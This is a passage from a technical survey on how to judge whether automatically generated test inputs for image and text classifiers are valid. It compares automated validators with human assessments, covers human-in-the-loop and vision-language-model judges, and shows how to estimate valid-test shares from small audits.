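| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST, SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 93 |
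| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 68 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 73 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 74 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 75 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 76 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

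On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images. In the slides for their conference talk, Riccio and Tonella reported that people found 88% of the images valid and that 69% of the valid images kept their label.

Both validators accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers. People agreed on 74 of them and could read 67, but only about six of those still showed a 5. In the other 61 or so, the answer that SINVAD recorded as wrong may have been correct. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD strays too far because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training.

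Assessors' reading mistakes may also have lowered the label figures for SVHN. DLFuzz adds faint noise, which is unlikely to turn one digit into another, yet only 50% of its valid SVHN images kept their label, compared with 99% of its valid MNIST images. Some assessors may have misread small, blurry pictures or read a neighbouring digit on the number plate. If so, SINVAD's 9% is probably somewhat too low as well.

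People confirmed about half of the 1,080 images as true failures (about 537, calculated from the percentages). Neither validator checks labels, so a tester could not have identified those images with any cut-off.

### Why 78% accuracy is a poor result

Accuracy here is the share of images on which the validator and the human assessors gave the same verdict. The counts that Riccio and Tonella published for each generator add up to 914 images on which both assessors agreed, of which they judged 819 valid and 95 invalid.

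| Rule | Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 of 819 | 40 of 95 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 712 of 819 | 29 of 95 | 81% |
| Accept everything | 819 of 819 | 0 of 95 | 90% |

These totals do not appear in the paper, so anyone who relies on them should check the sums. The published tables also contradict each other once, on DLFuzz for MNIST. In one table, SelfOracle accepts 85% of the images, while in the other it accepts all 99 images on which people agreed. If the 85% figure is right, SelfOracle's accuracy is at most 80%.

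The published accuracies are slightly different, at 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle, because they average the results for each dataset, so ImageNet's 70 images count as much as MNIST's 478. Accepting every input as valid scores 88% under the same averaging, which is still better than either validator.

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the images are valid. Catching the rare invalid images raises a validator's accuracy only slightly, while rejecting even a small share of the valid ones lowers it a lot. A validator that accepts everything scores well but filters nothing, so a tester also needs to know how many invalid images a validator removes and how many valid ones it rejects. About 10% of the 914 images were invalid, compared with about 8.5% of the images each validator accepted. For this small improvement, SelfOracle rejected 107 valid images and DAIV rejected 216.

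SelfOracle rejected 3.7 valid images for every invalid one it rejected, and DAIV rejected 5.4. Using SelfOracle therefore makes sense only if accepting an invalid image is at least 3.7 times as bad for the tester as rejecting a valid one. That could be true where a person has to investigate every failure and the generator can easily produce more images.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

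$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the two verdicts were unrelated. People called 89.6% of the images valid and SelfOracle accepted 85.1%. By chance, both would accept 76.3% and both would reject 1.5%, so $p_e = 0.778$. With $p_o = 0.811$, kappa is 0.15. For DAIV it is 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

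Even these values overstate how well the validators work. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were among DeepJanus's house-number images, where it rejected 75 of 76. Among all the other images, it rejected 61 that people could read and accepted all 65 that they could not. SelfOracle had flagged one generator's output as unusual without separating valid images from invalid ones.

DAIV rejected all 76 of those house-number images, of which 30 were invalid. The other ten of its 40 correct rejections were house numbers generated by DeepXplore. Of the DeepXplore house numbers that DAIV rejected, 24% were invalid, compared with 22% of those it accepted.

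The validators did worst on DeepXplore's MNIST digits. People judged 75 of them valid and 18 invalid. Both validators accepted all 18 invalid images, while DAIV rejected 65 of the valid ones and SelfOracle 60. Riccio and Tonella report that DeepXplore's brightness effect turned some seeds almost completely white or black. Density models tend to give plain images good scores, so these are probably the invalid images that the validators accepted. The validators rejected readable digits because their backgrounds were not quite black.

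Changing the cut-off would not have fixed this. Each validator ranks images by a single score, and all 18 invalid digits scored better than the readable digits it rejected. A looser cut-off would accept those readable digits but also all 18 invalid ones, while one strict enough to reject all 18 would still reject the same readable digits.

Riccio and Tonella also ran a statistical test for each generator, comparing how many images people and a validator accepted. Such a test can miss disagreement about which images are invalid. If people and a validator each reject 10 of 100 images, but none of the same ones, their totals match even though they disagree on 20 images.

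### Readable outlines and meaningless patchworks

DeepJanus's house numbers and SINVAD's ImageNet pictures are useful hard cases because the validators err in opposite directions on them.

People agreed on 76 of the black-and-white outlines from DeepJanus and could read 46 of these, but the validators rejected almost all of them. Rejecting them is a mistake if "valid" means recognisable, but correct if it means in-distribution, since SVHN consists of colour photographs. A tester who wants realistic inputs would also reject the outlines, because a street camera would not record them.

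The loss to testing was small in this case because only about four of the 46 readable outlines still showed a 5. The rest would need new labels, and some of the network's apparent errors might then turn out to be correct.

Both automated validators accepted all 20 images that SINVAD generated for ImageNet, including those that were patchworks of texture. Two human assessors agreed with each other on only ten of the images, calling six valid and four invalid.

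Both errors occur because the validators respond to low-level features, while people respond to what the picture shows. Riccio and Tonella suggest adding images with imperceptible noise to the validators' training data and using information from people about what images mean. Noisy training images might prevent many of DAIV's 59 wrong rejections of DLFuzz's digits, but they would not help with the patchworks, since the validators already accept too many of those.

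### Other validators, judged by other people

Validators that don't use VAEs also score low. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) compared four validators with human labels. Two were DAIV and PixelCNN++, which models density pixel by pixel. The other two measure distances between learned features. DeepKNN measures how far an image lies from its 50th-nearest training image (100th for driving photographs). DeepSVDD trains a network to map the training data into a small sphere and rejects whatever falls outside.

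They took 100 random seeds from MNIST and 100 from a collection of driving photographs. They then ran DLFuzz, SINVAD and three variants of DeepXplore on each. The last row of this table is again calculated from the published counts:

| Rule | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on driving photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 51% | 60% |
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 62% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 72% |
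| Accept everything | 84% | 75% |

Only DeepSVDD did better than accepting every input, and only on one dataset, by two percentage points. The feature-based validators still did better than the others. Rejection by DeepKNN was a weak but real sign that an MNIST image was invalid, since 29% of the 133 images it rejected were invalid, compared with 16% of all 500.

People rejected all 100 of SINVAD's driving pictures because they were so blurred. DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all of them, and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75, but it also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's driving pictures, which people found acceptable.

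Zhang and colleagues also asked people to judge inputs from a guided search, which Dola and colleagues had not done in their experiment with a density term. When DAIV guided the DeepXplore variant that adds small dark squares, every saved MNIST digit passed DAIV by design. People accepted 83% of these digits, compared with 80% without the guidance. With 100 seeds, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Across the eight combinations of generator and validator they tried, people's acceptance rose by two to ten points in four and stayed the same in the other four, three of which were already at 100%.

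A validator can also learn directly from people's answers. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on the human labels from the 2023 study. They report up to 14% higher accuracy than the best of six other validators, including language models that can read images. This approach addresses the mismatch between familiar features and meaning, but it needs enough invalid examples. In the 2023 data, both assessors rejected only 19 MNIST images, 70 house numbers and six ImageNet pictures. DeepNaqqal adds slightly altered copies to make up for the shortage, but copies of six pictures cover few of the ways a picture can be meaningless. Its accuracy should also be compared with that of accepting every input.

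### How far people agree with each other

All these comparisons treat people's answers as the truth. The two assessors in the 2023 study agreed on whether an image was valid for 96% of the MNIST images, but for only 68% to 76% of the house numbers, depending on the generator. Some of this agreement is chance. If each assessor says "valid" with probability $p$, whatever the picture shows, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Using that as $p_e$ gives these values, calculated from the published counts:

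| Images | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6% | 88.7% | 0.61 |
| SVHN | 73.2% | 60.2% | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, all generators | 87.5% | 76.3% | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD only | 50.0% | 50.5% | −0.01 |

Over all 1,080 images, kappa between the two assessors is 0.44. Human judgement is therefore far from a perfect standard, but people agree with each other much better than either validator agrees with them. The comparison also favours the validators, since Riccio and Tonella scored them only on images where people agreed.

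On SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, the assessors agreed no more often than if each had guessed at random with a slight lean towards "valid". Such guessing would produce about six pictures that both call valid and four that both call invalid, and those were the counts observed. This weakens the evidence from the patchworks. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because every survey mixed images from all the generators and the assessors agreed on all 60 of the other ImageNet pictures. People seem unable to settle whether SINVAD's pictures show an object at all. If validity requires a confident label, that is a reason to count these pictures as invalid rather than exclude them.

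Discarding images on which the two assessors disagreed generally makes generators look better. It removed 134 of the 500 house-number (SVHN) images. If an image counts as valid only when both assessors can assign a label, the overall share of valid images falls from 90% to 76%. By the same rule, the share is 59% on SVHN and 30% for SINVAD on ImageNet.

The attention check excludes some careless workers but not all. Someone clicking at random would pass it about one time in 11 on the digit surveys, which offered ten digits and a "not a digit" option, and one time in four on the ImageNet surveys, which offered four options. Passing also shows only that a person can recognise an easy picture. Adding unaltered SVHN images to the surveys would show how much of the disagreement comes from the dataset's poor image quality and how much from the generators.

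### What the question allows people to answer

People's verdicts also depend on which answers the survey offers. On ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella let people answer "pizza" (the class the network had predicted), "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects". Choosing "another real-world object" is weaker evidence of validity than naming a digit, because the object may not belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

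Their digit surveys had no option for "unsure", so people had no way to report that a digit was ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues added an option for a digit outside the ten classes, such as an 11, and treated it as invalid. For the driving photographs, they asked whether a real drive could have produced the picture, for example whether the road was clear enough to steer with confidence. That question combines realism with recognisability, so foggy pictures that a tester might want to keep could fail it.

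Human judgements of SINVAD's MNIST digits differed greatly between the two studies. In the 2023 study, the two assessors agreed on 96 digits and judged all of them valid, while people in the 2024 study judged only 52 of 100 valid. DAIV accepted nearly all the digits in both studies, so its accuracy on them was 98% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

The survey options can't fully explain this gap. The 2023 study used only 5s as seeds and discarded disagreements. The 2024 study used random digits and a different classifier, and asked a third person to decide whenever two disagreed. Zhang and colleagues describe SINVAD's images as excessively blurred, so the images may also have been worse. Given this gap, quoting a validator's accuracy without saying who judged which images, and how, can mislead readers.

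Riccio and Tonella define validity by what a domain expert can recognise, but their assessors were crowd workers, and Zhang and colleagues relied on four volunteers. Nearly any adult is an expert on handwritten digits. But with the ultrasound images discussed earlier, a crowd worker might accept an anatomically impossible picture or reject an ordinary one because it looks like grey static. Results from digits are therefore weak evidence of how well crowds, or validators trained on their answers, would do in medicine.

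### Newer generators

The 2023 study did not include diffusion models. Maryam and colleagues compared them with VAEs and GANs under an identical search, in a benchmark they presented at a software-testing conference in April 2025. They used no automated validators, since these don't check labels. Instead, 364 crowd workers judged the misclassified images, again with two people for each image. The ImageNet surveys named nine classes, up from two in the 2023 study.

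Each cell in this table gives the number of misclassified images, then how many of them both people found valid, then how many of those kept their label. The counts combine the benchmark's two step sizes:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 103 / 75 / 38 | 104 / 73 / 47 | 131 / 55 / 18 |
| SVHN | 99 / 43 / 15 | 119 / 41 / 20 | 161 / 48 / 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71 / 29 / 9 | 115 / 43 / 9 | 165 / 101 / 66 |
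| ImageNet, teddy bears | 28 / 25 / 18 | 170 / 134 / 46 | 173 / 161 / 85 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 50 / 43 / 36 | 186 / 163 / 80 | 144 / 143 / 128 |

People found 1,177 of the 1,819 images valid (65%), and 634 of the 1,819 (35%) were true failures. The 65% counts images people disagreed on as not valid, so the comparable figure from the 2023 study is 76%, not 88% or 90%.

The lower share of true failures doesn't mean that generators have got worse. In 2023, half of the images were true failures, but that average includes DeepXplore and DLFuzz, whose images stay close to their seeds and so tend to keep the label. The share was about 38% for SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, which, like all the newer generators, work inside a generative model.

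Diffusion models were clearly best on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and worst on MNIST. According to the paper's text, they preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 37 against 5 for that setting, or about seven times as many. VAEs kept a high share of labels on ImageNet, but the classifier recognised only 14 of their 100 teddy-bear seeds and 25 of their 100 pizza seeds, so they produced few tests.

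A larger search step substantially lowered the share of true failures only on SVHN, from 27 of 135 (20%) to 27 of 244 (11%). On MNIST the share rose from 13 of 56 (23%) to 90 of 282 (32%).

The source of each model's seeds affects the label counts. The VAE started from real test images that people had labelled. The GAN and the diffusion model generated their own seeds from a requested class, and only the classifier under test checked that a seed showed that class. If the classifier accepted a poor seed, the expected label was doubtful before the search began.

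*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports the most recent human study, which compares a method called HyNeA with Mimicry, the GAN-based generator from the truncation experiments, and GIFTbench, the diffusion-based generator from the benchmark above. People rated the realism of ImageNet pictures from 1 to 5 and said whether the expected object was present ("yes", "no" or "unsure").

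| Generator | Label kept | Realism, scaled from 0 to 1 | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large and statistically significant, but the study was small. It collected 20 usable responses to two batches of pictures, each with ten from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, so the GIFTbench figures are based on four pictures. In the larger benchmark, 67% of the same generator's misclassified teddy bears and pizzas kept their label, although two people had to agree on each one.

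People may also accept more inputs as valid when asked a yes-or-no question about a named object than when asked to choose from a list of classes. For example, someone looking at a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6 could reasonably answer "yes" to both "Is this a 5?" and "Is this a 6?".

The respondents seldom chose "unsure" but often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a version of kappa for more than two people, close to the value for house numbers in the 2023 study. One person's confidence is therefore weak evidence that others would give the same answer.

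The same paper compared people's realism ratings with FID, a measure of the distance between sets of images. Lower FID went with higher realism across nine settings that control how strongly HyNeA alters a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.82. That supports using FID to choose a setting for this generator on ImageNet, but FID does not help decide whether a particular picture is valid. The paper also uses FID to choose settings for faces and driving scenes, which assumes the relationship holds there too.

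## Validating large test sets with few human labels

The studies that compared validators with human judgement paid people to look at every image, which is affordable for a thousand images but not for a hundred thousand. A tester who can afford to label only some of the images can use those labels to train a validator for that test set, or to measure how often an existing validator is wrong and correct its count of valid images.

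### Asking a person only about the doubtful images

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues at the University of Ottawa took the first approach in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025). They worked with SmartInside AI, which uses neural networks to detect defects in photographs of power lines. The company had pictures from South Korea and wanted to test its network for Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow. Some of the resulting images were useless, such as a white-out that hid the equipment.

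Their validator, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures. Some compare pixels, like the Structural Similarity Index, and others compare features from trained networks. Two of the 13 are VIF, which Hu and colleagues used, and the reconstruction error of a VAE. The program then works in a loop:

1. People label a random part of the image pairs as valid or invalid. In the experiments this was at least 10% of the set.
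2. The program trains a small classifier that predicts the label from the 13 measures. It is usually a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
3. The classifier predicts a label for every remaining pair. The program accepts each prediction whose confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.8.
4. The program picks a random batch of the pairs below the threshold and asks a person to label them.
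5. It retrains the classifier and returns to step 3 until no pairs are left.

The classifier has to be small because a person waits while it retrains in every round. Its training set also includes predictions accepted earlier, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence becomes a training example.

"Invalid" meant different things in the two datasets. For the power lines, two labellers rejected an image if it had lost key parts of the equipment, was badly distorted, had unnatural light or colour, or contained objects invented by the diffusion model. Experts from the company then checked the remaining images for defects, because the condition of the equipment had to stay the same. A cracked insulator, for example, had to stay cracked. A valid image was therefore both realistic and label-preserving. The two labellers agreed with a kappa of 0.69, and the researchers dropped the images on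 which the labellers disagreed. That left 6,493 pairs, 54.2% of them valid.

The second dataset contains 1,574 pairs from Hu and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 cars. Here a pair was valid if most people gave the altered image the same label as its original. By this criterion, 80.7% of the pairs were valid.

### What the 97% accuracy includes

These are the cheapest settings that reached the two accuracy levels the company asked for. The last column is calculated from the others:

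| Dataset | Pairs labelled by people | Accuracy on the whole set | Accuracy on pairs left to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 1,266 (19.5%) | 96% | 95.0% |
| Power lines | 2,792 (43.0%) | 99% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 cars | 768 (48.8%) | 96% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 cars | 1,292 (82.1%) | 99% | 94.4% |

The accuracy on the whole set counts every human label as correct, because the experiment simulated the person by looking up the stored answer. On the car pictures, a tester who labelled a random 48.8% and accepted everything else would already reach about 90%, so HiL-TV's 96% is only about six points better. On the power lines, the same approach would give only 63%, so HiL-TV's accuracy there comes mostly from the program. Ghobari and colleagues found these settings by trying 720 combinations per dataset and scoring them against the full set of labels, which a tester would not have.

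The difference between the datasets probably comes from the measures. On the power lines, the similarity of learned features had a correlation of 0.78 with validity, and VIF had 0.70. On the small car pictures, no measure had a correlation above 0.28 in either direction. The VAE's reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.02 on the power lines, which the researchers attribute to using the same VAE design for both datasets.

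The 97% average accuracy comes from a separate comparison with two single-measure validators. All methods received labels for 25%, 50% or 75% of each dataset, so even the smallest budget meant labelling about 1,600 power-line pairs. Using all 13 measures without the loop raised accuracy by an average of 4.6% over VIF and 15% over the VAE. The loop added another 7.5%. The abstract gives the gain from multiple measures as 5.4% and the total gain as at least 12.9%, but the body of the paper reports 5.4% as the gain in precision. The accuracy gains of 4.6% and 7.5% add up to 12.1%.

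Some of the loop's gain may come from how the researchers scored it. The paper says every method had the same training and test sets, but the loop chooses many of its own training pairs. If the researchers removed those pairs from HiL-TV's test set, they also removed the hardest cases.

The method helps when a company has thousands of similar images and a few days of labelling time, but even with it, a hundred labels are not enough.

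### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in text, so a tester can ask it whether a generated image is acceptable. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They used six editing tools, two rule-based and four generative, to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs from car cameras, which gave 960 altered images.

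Each judge saw the original and the altered image, and was to accept the altered one only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The judges also assessed 160 real photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

| Judge | Real images accepted | Altered images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 43.8% |

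On altered images, agreement was highest between Claude and GPT-4o (kappa 0.69), followed by GPT-4o and Gemini (0.45) and Claude and Gemini (0.37). A tester using Gemini would discard more than half of the images, while a tester using Claude would discard a quarter.

Comparing Gemini's two figures is not quite a fair test of how well it detects generated images. For real photographs, the judges saw a single image and only had to say whether the weather was convincing, so they could not reject an image for having changed the scene. The 43.8% also averages over very different tools. Gemini accepted 85% of the images from the best generative model and 1.3% of those from each rule-based tool.

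Kappa was much lower on the real images, ranging from 0.13 to 0.33, mostly because the raters rejected so few of them. Given their acceptance rates and a kappa of 0.19, Claude and GPT-4o must have agreed on about 91% of the real images, compared with about 88% of the altered ones.

The study collected no human judgements of these images, so it can't show which judge is right. Ruck and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models' scores correlated well with human ratings of edited images, but they warn that this may not hold for weather in driving scenes. They recommend using the scores only to rank editing tools, and the top four tools kept the same order whether the jury was Gemini alone, the other two models, or all three.

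The reasons for rejection differed between tools. Almost all rejected images from one rule-based tool were rejected only because they looked artificial. For two of the generative models, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rejections were for altered scene content alone. Those images look real but may no longer match their original labels, which is more dangerous in a test set than looking artificial.

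### Judges compared with people

Other studies have checked such judges against human answers on generated images, and agreement ranges from poor to very good. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of model matters. It compared four open models with expert labels on 2,400 image-generator outputs. The best, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached a kappa of 0.81, and the worst reached 0.47.

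An automated judge's agreement with people also depends on how the tester asks the question. *GenOlympiad* (2026) had three people answer each of 365 questions about generated images and used the majority answer as the reference. On 117 harder questions, a judge that answered directly agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the procedure first tied the answer to evidence in the picture.

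The study closest to test generation is by Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*. They test models that answer questions about images, and they alter the image, the question or both. A judge then decides whether each apparent failure is real:

1. It receives the original input, the known correct answer and the altered input, and decides whether that answer still holds. It does not see the tested model's output, so the output can't influence the decision.
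2. In a separate call it sees the output and decides whether it is wrong.

Step 1 directly checks whether the label is preserved, which density models and uncertainty scores can't do. It is also easier than labelling an image from scratch, because the judge has a correct answer to compare with. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any of the tested models, which reduces the risk of shared mistakes.

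The judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 apparent failures (81.7%). In most of the others (21,961), the correct answer had changed, so the model may have been right. Nine graduate students then labelled a random sample from each category of reported failures, with two students per input and a third to settle disagreements. Depending on the category, they agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures in the sample. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 108,000 to 115,000 of the confirmed failures are real.

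A high precision doesn't show how many real failures a judge throws away.

### Generating from a written requirement

Another way to save labels is to decide what the image should show before generating it. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, start from requirements of the form "if the precondition holds, the network shall satisfy the postcondition". One example is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The method has three phases:

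1. A program labels each training image with terms from a glossary, such as "within 10 metres" or "wearing eyeglasses". It gets them from measurements of digit shapes, from a graph of the driving scene, or by questioning a vision-language model.
2. The tester selects the training images that meet the precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a large diffusion model.
3. The fine-tuned model generates images from the text of the precondition. The tester runs the network on them and checks the postcondition.

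Fine-tuning is necessary because Flux alone produced driving scenes with the wrong camera angle and cars going the wrong way. The expected output comes from the requirement, not from the label of a seed image, so the generated image only has to meet the requirement's precondition.

Mozumder and colleagues checked this with further classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving scenes, 91.9% of the generated images met the precondition, though the average for driving was 82.3%. These classifiers are imperfect references. Real face photographs whose labels met the precondition passed only 85.2% of the time, less often than the generated faces, partly because some of the dataset's labels were wrong.

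Several of the researchers also independently examined 30 random failing images from each of the ten cases in which more than 10% of tests failed. They found all 300 images realistic and disagreed about the precondition for only 1.7% of them.

In one of the ten cases, every failure examined was a false positive. The requirement was that the network shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres in front. All 30 failing images showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The paper reports false positive rates below 11.5% for all ten cases, but these are shares of all generated tests, not of the failures examined.

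A high match rate across all generated images is therefore weak evidence about whether the failing ones match. A network that works well passes the correct images, so the failures are mostly the generator's mistakes. When the researchers removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image also broke the precondition.

A requirement can be at fault. One requirement was that the network shall decelerate at a red or yellow light, and many failing images showed a red light far down the road. These images met the precondition, but a developer might reasonably add "within 25 metres" to the requirement instead of changing the network.

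### Correcting a validator's count

Suppose that a generator produces 1,000 failing tests and a validator accepts 800. The share of valid tests is not 80%, because the validator accepts some invalid tests and rejects some valid ones. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of valid tests that it accepts, and its specificity $c$ is the share of invalid tests that it rejects. If $\pi$ is the true share of valid tests, the share it accepts is

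$$a = \pi s + (1 - \pi)(1 - c).$$

The first term counts valid tests that pass, and the second counts invalid tests that slip through. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{a + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.40$,

$$\pi = \frac{0.80 + 0.40 - 1}{0.95 + 0.40 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 0.57.$$

About 571 of the 1,000 tests are valid. The validator accepts 543 of these and 257 of the 429 invalid ones, so only 68% of the 800 tests it accepts are valid.

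The sensitivity and specificity have to come from people. Suppose that they label 100 randomly chosen failing tests, with these results:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Validator rejects | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The sensitivity is 54/57, or 0.95, and the specificity is 17/43, or 0.40. But the table also gives the answer directly, since 57 of the 100 tests are valid. The 95% margin of error for that share is

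$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{100}} \approx 0.097,$$

or about ±10 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 47% and 67%. Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels, or somewhat fewer if the sample is a large part of the whole set.

Putting the two estimated rates into the formula makes worse use of the same labels, because dividing by only 0.35 magnifies errors. If the true specificity were 0.30 instead of 0.40, the result would be 40% instead of 57%, and 43 invalid tests are too few to distinguish between those two specificities. The margin of error is about ±20 percentage points. The formula is useful when an earlier, larger audit of the same generator has already provided good estimates of both rates.

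A better way to use the validator is to apply the audited shares to the accepted and rejected tests separately:

$$800 \times \frac{54}{80} + 200 \times \frac{3}{20} = 570.$$

This lowers the margin to about ±9 points, as much as labelling about 23 more tests would. A more accurate validator would save many more labels.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), two judges estimated that a model gave a certain kind of unsupported answer about an image 39% and 49% of the time, while people found a rate of 24.6%. Multiplying each estimate by the judge's precision and dividing by the judge's sensitivity gives 24.6%. This match is guaranteed because the precision and sensitivity came from the same human labels, but without those labels nobody would have known how far off the judges were.

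### How to draw the audit

The margin of ±10 points holds only for a random sample. Labels from an active-learning loop such as HiL-TV's can't be reused for this estimate, because the loop selects images its classifier is unsure about. Using the first 100 tests doesn't work either, because they may all come from a few seeds.

The tester can sample the accepted and rejected tests separately if the results are weighted by the size of each group. In the example, 50 accepted tests would contain about 34 valid ones, and 50 rejected tests about 7. Adding these up without weights would suggest that 41% of the tests are valid.

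Tests from the same seed tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Suppose 100 audited tests come from ten seeds, ten from each, and their validity has a correlation of 0.3 within a seed. They provide as much information as $100/(1 + 9 \times 0.3) \approx 27$ independent tests, and the margin of error grows to about ±19 points. When Duan and colleagues compare methods, they account for this by resampling whole source images instead of single tests.

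The labelled sample also has to come from the same generator as the test set, because a validator's error rates depend on the kind of fault in the images. SelfOracle, for example, caught nearly all of DeepJanus's invalid house numbers but no invalid images from other generators, so an audit on DeepJanus alone would have greatly overstated its ability to detect the others' faults. A new version of the tested network also requires a new audit, since many generators are guided by the network's errors and will produce different images.

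Human labels contain errors, as the disagreement between assessors showed, and the margin doesn't include them. Collecting two labels per input at least shows how large the problem is.

### Claims that need no labels

Without labels, a tester can report that 800 of 1,000 failing tests passed a named validator at a stated cut-off, but this doesn't limit how many of the 1,000 are valid. All of them could be valid if the validator wrongly rejects 20% of valid tests, or all could be invalid if it wrongly accepts 80% of invalid ones. A validator that does better than chance could have either error rate. In the truncation experiments by Merabishvili and colleagues, people rejected many of the MNIST images they saw, even though every image shown had already passed an automated screen.

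Acceptance rates give a fair comparison of generators only if the validator makes errors at the same rates on each. Suppose that a second generator also produces 57% valid tests, but its invalid tests are harder to spot and the validator rejects only 10% of them. The validator then accepts 93% of the second generator's tests, compared with 80% of the first's, although both produce the same share of valid tests.

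A tester can still catch some bad validators with little effort, by checking whether they accept the original test set and reject noise or pictures from an unrelated collection, such as clothing when the test set contains digits. A validator that passes this easy check may still fail on generated tests.

A tester can also report that the network broke a metamorphic relation and state the assumption that the transformation preserves the label. Few people would dispute this for a five-degree rotation of a digit, but for a diffusion model's edit, someone has to look at the picture to tell.

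## Validity checks for text inputs and language models

A generator can change every pixel of a picture slightly without anyone noticing, but readers can see every changed word in a text, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The general criteria apply to text in a different form. A text input should be natural, meaning it reads as though a person wrote it. Testers usually try to keep the meaning the same to preserve the label. A realistic text resembles what users of the system write.

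### One changed word

Suppose a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, correctly labels "The film has a childlike sense of humour" as positive. A test generator then replaces "childlike" with "childish", which a thesaurus lists as a synonym. The new sentence is just as fluent, and a reviewer could have written it, but it is now a complaint. If the classifier labels it negative, the classifier is right, but the generator records a failure because the expected label is still positive.

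*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar case from TextFooler, a generator that replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a film review, and the classifier's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. "Hardly" and "just" are close in meaning in "I had hardly sat down" and "I had just sat down", but not before an adjective. The review still calls the film "a ho-hum affair", so people might disagree about how to label the changed version.

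An edit can change the meaning of a text without changing the correct answer. If a positive film review is edited to say that the reviewer watched the film at the cinema instead of at home, the facts change but the review is still positive. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer for a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's.

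### Perplexity

To check whether a text is natural, testers often use a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text of $N$ words:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Lower perplexity suggests more natural text. If the model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is $1000^{1/4}$, or about 5.6. Replacing the last word with one that is half as likely raises the perplexity to about 6.7.

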